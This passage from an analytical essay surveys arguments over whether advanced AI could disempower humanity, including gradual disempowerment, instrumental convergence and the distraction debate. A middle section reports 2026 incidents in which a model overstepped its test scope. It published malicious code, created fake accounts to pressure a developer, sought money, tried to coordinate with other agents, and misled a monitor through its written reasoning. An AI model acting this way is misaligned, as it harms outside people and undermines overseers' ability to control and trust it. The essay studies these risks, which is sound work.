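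Carlsmith's argument allows for many AI agents, in conflict with one another as well as with people, whereas an off switch is easiest to imagine with a single machine opposing humanity. He thinks the agents would be so capable that together they would hold most of the world's power, or could if they chose to take it, without needing to agree on a plan.

When listeners can't believe that one AI could take over the world, he compares humans with chimpanzees. No individual human has taken over the world, and humans never met to coordinate against other species, yet humans as a species hold most of the power.

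If the comparison between humans and chimpanzees holds, rivalry between AI systems is much less reassuring. Humans have fought one another throughout their history, and this has not improved the position of chimpanzees. Competing AI systems would protect people only if some of them sided with people or found them worth having as partners. Humans have a better chance of this than chimpanzees did, because they can own property and make agreements.

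An audience member objected that there was no single event in which humans rose up against the chimpanzees. Carlsmith agreed and said the comparison had "tons of limitations". Later he named the most important one, which is that the apes did not build humans. People are designing AI on purpose, and they know they might be making something more powerful than themselves. He also admitted that discussions tend to skip the step from great cognitive ability to dominant power. By the time anyone builds agents that capable, the world will contain new technology and other AI systems, some of which may be on humanity's side.

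Another listener argued that nothing chimpanzees thought or tried made any difference, so nothing people do will matter if AI is strong enough to win, and they don't need to do anything if it isn't. Carlsmith replied that if those were the only two possibilities, the only remedy would be not to build such systems. He thinks there is a middle possibility, in which people prepare in advance and use AI's own labour to learn how to make it safe.

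Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, gives another objection to the comparison. The gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. An AI system could have much more of what humans have, but the gap between it and humans would not be like the gap between humans and an animal without language. History lends this some support. People were about as clever as they are now for tens of thousands of years before they had farms or cities, so cleverness alone did not give them control of the planet. They gained it through knowledge that accumulated over generations.

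That is a good reply to anyone who infers great power directly from great intelligence, and Carlsmith's argument relies on that inference. It is less reassuring about AI, because AI systems do not have to start where early humans did. Developers train them on much of what people have written down. Carlsmith also uses the apes to make a narrower point, that a group can lose its power without anyone planning or leading the takeover. That point does not depend on how wide the gap is.

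### Whether AI's gain must be humanity's loss

Suppose that AI systems do become powerful. Bales asks whether humans must then lose power, a step he thinks other writers have neglected. For the sake of the question he assumes that AI systems will seek power, get it, and have no concern for human flourishing. (Whether they would want it is a separate dispute.)

His answer distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses power by definition. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. Instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power, is a claim about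 power-to, so anyone who infers human disempowerment directly from it has switched meanings.

There are longer routes to the same conclusion, and Bales follows them to three different destinations:

- Domination: AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to make decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and social ties.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction civilisation takes.

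AI would dominate people only under special conditions. Weak AI could not do it, and sufficiently strong AI may have no reason to, because it can do any job better than a human worker and human resistance would not threaten it. AI would have both the ability to control people and something to gain from it only at a level of capability in between, which Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". Even then, force would have to work better than trade. Countries often buy each other's goods instead of invading because war harms even the winner, and AI systems might choose trade for the same reason.

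But people who are useless to a very powerful AI system aren't necessarily safe from it. It could leave them alone, or it could take the land and energy they live on without ever giving them an order. How much it would take depends on how broad its goals are. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, by any means and over any length of time, may never have enough. Goals this broad make the most radical outcomes plausible, and Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have them.

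Even an AI with very broad goals might leave humans to govern themselves on Earth. If humans had sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first attack, Earth might not be worth the fight, and the AI could build its civilisation across the rest of the galaxy instead. Bales is inclined to count this as disenfranchisement, because humans would have no say in most of what happened, but plenty of people would settle for it.

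Bales finds the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if AI systems are radically more capable than humans, have very broad goals and pursue power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled, though he leans towards scepticism. His analysis gives considerable support to people who doubt that capable AI would disempower humans, because it shows how much must be true before such AI would leave people powerless.

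However, the argument doesn't cover every case. In his footnotes, Bales sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals, each taking a little, could together have the same effect as a single system with insatiable goals. He compares this to locusts stripping a field, and says the interactions between such systems would need a separate paper.

### Losing influence when nobody seizes it

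Kulveit and colleagues focus almost their entire case on this neglected issue. They observe that people steer the economy, the state and the culture explicitly, when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and implicitly, because none of these systems can run without them. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Every modern society has depended on people in this way, so it is easy to overlook how much influence that gives them.

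The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its income from oil or similar sources rather than from taxing its citizens. Such governments tend to become more independent of their citizens. Exceptions such as Norway suggest that good institutions can survive the loss of one form of dependence on citizens if the institutions were already in place. But an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which it would not.

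A gradual loss of control would bypass most of the defences cited in the case for vulnerability doubt. Slow adoption wouldn't prevent it, since a decline that took fifty years would have the same result. AI's dependence on people protects them today, but companies and governments would remove that protection themselves, one job at a time, for ordinary commercial and military reasons. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to a firm that doesn't. People would still be able to switch AI off, but doing so would become more disruptive every year.

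The paper takes the argument from distributed power more seriously and gives it its own section. States regulate markets and culture influences governments, so perhaps the parts of society that still serve people would correct the parts that had stopped. The paper's first answer is that such influence works in both directions. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes. The second is that correcting one part of society can move the problem to another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then lose their leverage over the state just as they came to depend on it for their living, because it would no longer need their taxes.

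Competition could keep people from taking back what they had given to AIs, even if they noticed the loss. A listener at Carlsmith's talk raised a small example of giving something away, the habit of letting a chatbot do tasks that one would benefit from doing oneself. Carlsmith was inclined not to count this as disempowerment until the AIs "won't give it back". In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the AIs might give everything back on request, but a company that asked would go bankrupt and a country that asked would fall behind its rivals.

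They also compare humans' possible future to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which are more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making art and new media for sharing it, yet marginal within the states around them. Humans could similarly flourish by their own standards while having little influence on society as a whole. In some ways this comparison works better than the one with apes, because Indigenous peoples and settlers could talk, trade and sign treaties, which chimpanzees could not do with humans. But it is an imperfect guide to a peaceful decline, because conquest caused so much of the marginalization.

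People might not be as helpless to coordinate as all this implies. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, the advisers could explain what was happening and negotiate a remedy. In the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that even perfectly loyal advisers might fail at this. He said his view depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. He said he wasn't certain, and nobody has evidence that would settle the question.

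### Corn, viruses and an opponent that plans

A media scholar in the audience at Carlsmith's talk accepted his formulation of the problem and found his proposed responses sensible, but was less worried than he was about human vulnerability. Carlsmith had argued that once AI systems have a real option to disempower humanity, they must reject it the first time, because nobody could go back and retrain them afterwards. The scholar thought this resembled many older problems of living alongside things that act on us.

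Carlsmith had remarked that viruses are not very smart, but the scholar thought they were extremely smart if not judged by human standards. The scholar also said that corn has evolved along with people, and has benefited so much that one might say it is running things. In this view, people reach an equilibrium with the many entities that have some influence over human affairs, and would do the same with AI.

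Carlsmith asked whether media had a chance to take over the world. The scholar answered that people say so all the time. Carlsmith said he meant taking over in a more robust sense, in which neither corn nor viruses have taken over anything. His main reply was that an intelligent opponent models your strategy and responds to it. During the pandemic, he said, COVID was not thinking about how people would develop vaccines, infiltrating the laboratories or planning its next disruption. He added that climate change is a hard problem, but the climate is "not trying to be a problem".

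They disagreed partly over words. The scholar meant influence, which corn has plenty of. Carlsmith meant the ability to shut humans out permanently. He seems right that corn lacks this ability, because farmers could plant something else next spring and corn couldn't stop them.

They also disagreed about whether foresight makes an opponent different in kind. The scholar was right that adaptation can be formidable without a mind, since viruses get round vaccines through mutation and selection. But a virus has to try out its variants in the open, where people can watch and respond, while an opponent that plans can test its options without revealing them, and wait. This matters for the scholar's hope for an equilibrium, because people reach one by making mistakes and correcting them, and a planner could hold back until there was no time for correction.

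Carlsmith's reply also has a gap. It describes AI as an opponent, but whether AI would be one depends on its motivation, not on how vulnerable people are. He partly acknowledged this when he said that AI is trying to harm people "in a bad case". Neither he nor the scholar pursued the question, though the scholar could have accepted everything about planning and still answered that a planner with no conflict with humanity is no more alarming than corn.

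Corn is a better analogy for gradual disempowerment than for a robot rebellion. It spread across continents and rearranged whole economies without any plan. The relationship has stayed tolerable for people largely because modern corn barely reproduces unless someone sows it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the ideas and customs the scholar studies. These have always needed human hosts, so the ones that ruined their hosts tended to die out with them. If AI systems could make, spread and consume culture among themselves, that limit would disappear. For a scholar who trusts in co-evolution, whether AI will keep needing people is therefore a more pressing question than whether viruses are smart.

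Carlsmith and the scholar ended the exchange closer in their views than they began. Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to symbiosis as a picture of a good future with many kinds of AI, and added that nature also contains predators and invasive species. The scholar had already agreed that "we need to do all these things" and disputed only how new they were.

### What would count as evidence

Slow adoption alone would not show which of these views is right. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Prosperity would not settle the question either, because the milder form of gradual disempowerment would come with fast growth and rising incomes. And while AI systems are too weak to take over, the fact that they haven't is little evidence of what would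 happen if they were stronger.

Two predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better test. One is their prediction about persuasion, and the other is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. If AI clearly beat such teams at both, the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor see on AI's power would look weaker, and the powers that Swoboda and colleagues attribute to a superintelligence would seem less like a product of how the term is defined. If AI still had not done so after several more generations of models, vulnerability doubt would become more plausible.

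They also acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they judged the field nowhere close to that. METR's guess that AI's help accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this judgment harder to maintain, but does not show it was wrong, because people still direct the research. Narayanan evidently thinks the thesis could survive recursive self-improvement, since O'Reilly quotes him as saying that even this would not be an exception to the usual patterns. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly every step of the pair's argument, from slow diffusion to the claim that control without alignment is enough. Developers can test the last claim by setting capable systems against the controls meant to contain them and counting the escapes.

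Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring gradual disempowerment by tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. A steady rise in these figures in every rich country would support their account, but it would not show that the change was irreversible.

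The best evidence on whether people can keep control would come from attempts to take back work handed to AI. Suppose a hospital, a bank or an army gave AI an important function and later decided that this was a mistake. If institutions regularly took such functions back without too much difficulty, Schmidt's confidence in the off switch would be well supported. If they tried and found that the staff had gone, the skills had faded and competitors had moved ahead, they would have lost control of that function even though they could still switch the AI off.

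## The view that powerful AI would not seek control

Someone can accept that AI will become very capable, and that people might be unable to take back the work they gave it, but still see no reason it would turn against them. People want power partly because evolution gave them a taste for status and a fear of death, and nobody has to build either into a machine. This doubt about AI's motives has several versions, some much stronger than others. AI researchers raised many of these versions in interviews in 2022.

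### Reasons to expect obedient machines

The simplest version of this view is that AI is a tool. A chess program can beat every living player, but it does nothing between games. According to *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical debate, the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that developers could and should build advanced AI without goals of its own. Carlsmith partly agrees. In an essay that covers the subject of his talk in more detail, he says people could probably get a lot of useful mental work from AI systems that do not plan coherently, know little about their own situation, or aim only at short-term results.

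The tool view is a good argument about what people could build, but a weaker prediction of what they will build. A system that can pursue an aim through many steps without supervision is worth more to customers than one that waits for the next instruction. Experts still disagree about whether to think of AI as a tool or an agent. But Carlsmith recalled a time when people thought it silly to expect anyone to build AI agents, and three years later his web browser displayed an invitation to deploy one.

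Another argument, which Bales and colleagues associate with Steven Pinker, is that people design these systems and so can design them not to cause large-scale harm. A catastrophe would also be bad for business, so even a company that cared only about profit would invest in safety.

Developers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose what the system ends up pursuing. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score, and changes in ways that raise the score. One system was scored on its points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The score didn't capture what the designers wanted, but training can go wrong even with a good score. Another system learned to gather apples while avoiding monsters, and to pick up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in places without monsters,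 where they were useless.

A doubter can answer that these are ordinary bugs. Somebody noticed the boat going in circles, and engineers can usually fix the problems they notice. Aircraft became safe through a long series of crashes and corrections. This argument is strong for faults that appear early and do limited damage, but much weaker for a fault that appears only when a system first has a real chance to disempower people, because by then a correction would come too late.

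Language models have also weakened the older worry that an AI would grant wishes too literally, which writers on AI risk used to explain with stories about King Midas, golems and genies. A model trained on much of what people have written can explain why Midas would not have wanted his food turned to gold. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reflect on its own goals, and that such a system would seek ethical coherence rather than keep whatever goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. An AI could also understand what people want without acting on it, as con artists do.

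### Coffee, embezzlement and the price of power

Seizing power is also a bad way to achieve most goals. People who worry about AI sometimes say that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Carlsmith, who worries about AI himself, points out that the robot can fetch the coffee without becoming world dictator, and that fetching it directly is the better strategy. Becoming president would not help someone who needs a cup of coffee in the next five minutes, because it takes too long.

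He therefore sets out the conditions that have to hold before instrumental convergence is much help in predicting what a system will do. The system has to make plans and stick to them, using a model of the world accurate enough to show how power could help it. Its goals have to concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Seeking power also has to be the better choice overall in its situation.

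Carlsmith thinks ordinary commercial pressure will probably produce the planning and the concern for outcomes. He is less sure about the long time horizon, since many useful tasks are short, but people will also want AI to help a company grow over five years or to manage their retirement savings. He finds the case for the last condition much less clear and admits that he left this part of the argument too vague in some of his earlier work.

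His example is an office worker with access to the company's accounts who could embezzle money. More money would help her with almost anything she wants, so instrumental convergence applies to her. But the company doesn't rely only on her good character. It also has security measures, and she has to think about the law and what other people would say.

For example, suppose she values staying honest and keeping her job at 100, getting away with the money at 150, and going to prison at minus 1,000. With a 90% chance of success, stealing is worth 35 (0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000), so she stays honest. With a 99% chance, it is worth 138.5, so she steals, although her motives haven't changed. If she disliked theft enough to take 60 off the value of the stolen money, she would stay honest even if success were certain.

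The same reasoning explains why superintelligence would be a special case. A system that could take over easily, by many different methods, would run little risk of failing. It could also choose a method that avoided anything it was averse to, just as an embezzler with countless ways to take the money could pick one that involved no lying. Even a slight preference for power could then be enough to motivate a takeover. The coffee argument is right about systems with modest tasks and real obstacles, but it becomes less reassuring as AI gets stronger relative to people.

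Carlsmith thinks developers can shape both an AI system's motives and its options. Similarly, societies prevent crime partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it hard to commit.

Philosophers and AI researchers also dispute instrumental convergence itself, as Bales and colleagues report. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggests that it seems plausible only because people imagine machines to be like themselves. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the improved version's goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several of the supposedly universal subgoals and found only some of them plausible.

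Goertzel also argues, more usefully, that future systems will have particular goals, shaped by their training and by what people intend, so it may hardly matter whether seeking power would serve most imaginable goals. Bales and colleagues think both sides should take this into account. Gallow's negative results, for example, depend on assuming that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, but nobody trains an AI that way. A system might also seek power without instrumental convergence, if its training had rewarded it for valuing power in itself.

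### Relying on what AI wants

Someone who doubts that AI would be motivated to seek control may still accept that AI systems will be able to disempower humanity. Whether humans keep power would then depend on what those systems want, so this person has good reason to care how anyone could know. Someone who thinks that nobody will build superintelligence, or that people could always contain it, has a reason to feel safe that doesn't depend on what the AI is like.

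Being 95% sure that powerful AI systems would leave people in charge still leaves a one-in-twenty chance of permanent human disempowerment if people build them. To dismiss the risk altogether, someone would have to be far more certain, or also doubt that people will build such systems or that the systems could take control.

Rival AI systems might restrain any that misbehaved, but people would then depend on the motives of the whole group. Carlsmith notes that humans would be in serious trouble if each AI simply stopped working for the people who were supposed to instruct it.

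### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In 2026 several developers found that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In these tests, a model typically had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such cases involving its Claude models. In each case, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model called Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

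In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate case. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

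Much of the evidence supports people who doubt that AI will seek power. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case of similar severity. In AISI's own inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also think the model was probably trying to finish its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

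But a system can seek resources without wanting power. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 needed an email account to finish its exercise and a phone number to open the account, so it looked for money to pay for the number. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. As the coffee argument predicts, the model sought only what the exercise seemed to require. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nothing suggests that any model planned beyond them. No model was able to disempower humanity, so the incidents cannot show what a model would do if it could.

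Anthropic found that its agents did not coordinate, but in one run of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it deliberately left its login details in public for other agents taking the same test, and later added written instructions for working together.

The incidents weaken the argument from common sense most. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the attack in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When they also added an explicit statement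 that it must not attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The model could make the right judgement when asked, but that judgement did not reliably determine what it did during a task.

The incidents also showed that a model's motives are hard to establish. In July Anthropic said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. Mythos 5 had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Its written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning and about half when researchers hid it.

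The later models are encouraging for people who expect normal engineering to solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the Anthropic models released after it did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much this suspicion contributed to the improvement. In Anthropic's recreation of its worst case, two of these newer models still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

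Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 also casts doubt on the idea that what is good for business is good for safety. The company trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. Its checks before release had shown only a small difference between the two versions and had not indicated that the released model would misbehave so severely. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably correct the specific faults it found, but says that reliably aligning extremely powerful future models is an unsolved problem.

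Good behaviour in a test can also have more than one cause. In AISI's scenarios, neither Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. In the models' reasoning, Opus 5.5's grounds for holding back were mostly harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. In Carlsmith's office example, Opus 5.5 would be the employee who thinks stealing is wrong, and GPT-5.5 would be the one who couldn't get into the accounts. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models that hold back for practical reasons could attack more often where attacking is easier.

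## The view that other harms deserve the attention

Human mistakes helped cause the incidents of 2026, so a critic of the industry could accept everything the investigators found about the models and still blame the people in charge of them. On this view, society should spend its money and attention on what companies and governments are already doing with AI.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms of AI, is a prominent advocate of this view. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable ones. She thinks they want to police themselves and escape liability under existing laws. She calls the result "regulatory capture",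 in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

An executive who can choose the subject of a hearing has good reason to choose machines that nobody has built. A rule about those machines costs the company nothing this year, while a lawsuit over a biased hiring system costs it money now.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make this case in a review of 81 papers on AI escaping human control. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention to one possible future leaves less for other futures and for present problems. Almost none of the 81 papers discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, investment and the political climate, and only one dealt directly with the power of the large technology companies.

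Other critics name harms they think the public is missing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centres and AI weapons. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the framing of AI as an existential risk comes from wealthy people in rich countries, while places such as Kenya were suffering from misinformation campaigns before language models existed. Richards and colleagues are more conciliatory, arguing that work on present problems such as the military misuse of AI would also reduce the long-term danger.

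### Whether the warnings are marketing

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The more dangerous a product sounds, the more powerful it seems, which attracts investors. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) jokes that a machine able to end civilisation can surely handle a few work emails.

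Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives the example of an alarming story about GPT-4, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold. The story comes from the model's "system card", a document OpenAI published at release to describe the model's training and failures. The card left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped to produce the behaviour. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that frightening stories are better advertising than any they could buy.

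Neither Jacobin nor Serazio makes the crude form of the charge, which is that the people giving the warnings don't believe them. Jacobin accepts the good faith of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, and of Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

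Self-interest does not explain some of the most prominent warnings well. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), a talk about artificial superintelligence, Michael Nielsen says several people have told him that Geoffrey Hinton predicts doom to get rich from paid talks. Nielsen finds this hard to believe, because Hinton gave up the chance of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in company shares, while speaking might earn him hundreds of thousands. He is equally unconvinced by the opposite accusation, that sceptics dismiss the risk for money, because they have an even stronger interest in staying alive.

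Marcus is sure the warnings bring in money, whatever the motive behind them, and writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time somebody says AI will kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time.

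Neither side can say how much investors would have spent if nobody had mentioned extinction. But Swoboda and colleagues separate ChatGPT from the warnings too sharply. As Jacobin points out, fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, and OpenAI went on to make ChatGPT. This supports Marcus better than investors' reactions to headlines do, because the fear helped create one of the companies he complains about.

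The charge that AI warnings are marketing does not show that they are false. Firms that sell burglar alarms profit from talk of burglary, but burglary still happens. The charge is a reason to give less weight to an executive's word, but not to ignore people who gain nothing by agreeing with the executive. It can also make people less complacent. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* compares the warnings to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Most people who heard this would want someone to inspect the trucks.

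### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the wider complaint as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate, where they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist later.

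The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so whether to accept it depends on the evidence for them.

The evidence on investment is the weak correlation described above. Even if the effect is real, it need not distract from present harms, because some of the extra money could pay for work on them.

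On the second effect, Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent, but attribute this to their wealth and existing influence. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, by playing down the dangers. This is a fair point about the cause, but Gebru's complaint largely stands, because executives who would have had access to the government anyway may still use it to talk about superintelligence. Two days before Gebru's interview, Amodei and other AI executives were at the White House to meet President Trump.

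The third effect has the least support. Companies do not consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company would have little reason to do this if such warnings were good for business. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that present problems deserved everyone's full attention. Anyone who rejects what executives say because of their companies' interests would have to reject Clegg's argument too.

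Both sides cite California's SB 1047 when arguing over whether concern about future AI threats distracts lawmakers from present harms. The bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm, including harm from models "not yet known to exist". Bareis and colleagues report critics' complaints that such bills steered American debate towards speculative threats. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and that the Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

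The laws that passed therefore don't fit the claim that politicians neglect present harms. But a bill can be a distraction even if it fails, because it still takes up legislators' and campaigners' time. Settling the matter would require finding out what they would otherwise have done with that time.

The second premise is that when one AI risk gets more attention, others must get less. But attention to future AI could instead come at the expense of sport or celebrity gossip, and it could make people more curious about AI's other effects. Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations as signs that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. They admit that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data helps people whom a system would otherwise treat unfairly, but it may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and a team that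 spends time on one has less time for the other.

Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and one of them works for an organisation that campaigns on existential risk. They still make a good case that nobody has demonstrated a large distraction, though their evidence is too limited to rule out a moderate one.

### The Zurich experiments

The claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms is easier to test than other parts of the argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

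Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

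The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, in scale points. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
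| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm, and in the first study they increased it. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

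The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third study. But the third study had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The fall was probably due to chance, but a small effect in some groups remains possible.

People also rated the impact of existential harm, if it happened, about the same as that of immediate harm. This is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Many may have answered without really imagining it, in which case the ratings are weak evidence of how much it would concern them if it happened.

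The experiments also made distraction hard to detect, because the researchers asked everyone directly about immediate harms, a reminder that someone reading about killer robots in a newspaper would not get. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

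Showing individuals five headlines also cannot reveal what happens to budgets or legislation. A foundation might move its grants from work on AI bias to work on AI takeover even if public opinion stayed the same, and a parliamentary committee might hear from different witnesses. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about AI policy and a petition, but their main results concern the three ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Gebru, and Bareis and colleagues, care most about this institutional version of the complaint. Comparing grant records and hearing agendas from before and after 2023 would test it better.

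### The danger of people using AI badly

A respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and not evil AI. Richards and colleagues think that if AI does cause mass death, a stupid system is a likelier culprit than a brilliant one. A flawed program with control over nuclear weapons could be enough. Swoboda and colleagues turn this line of thought into the Argument from Human Frailty, which, slightly shortened, goes as follows:

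1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or takeover.

"Frailty" here includes ignorance, recklessness and malice, and the failings of organisations as well as individuals. The third premise is hard to dispute, because careful engineers and honest regulators are useful whatever AI turns out to be like.

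Swoboda and colleagues challenge the first premise by imagining researchers in separate places who each behave sensibly, but whose results become dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty. But if every bad outcome is counted as the result of some frailty, the premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance about AI.

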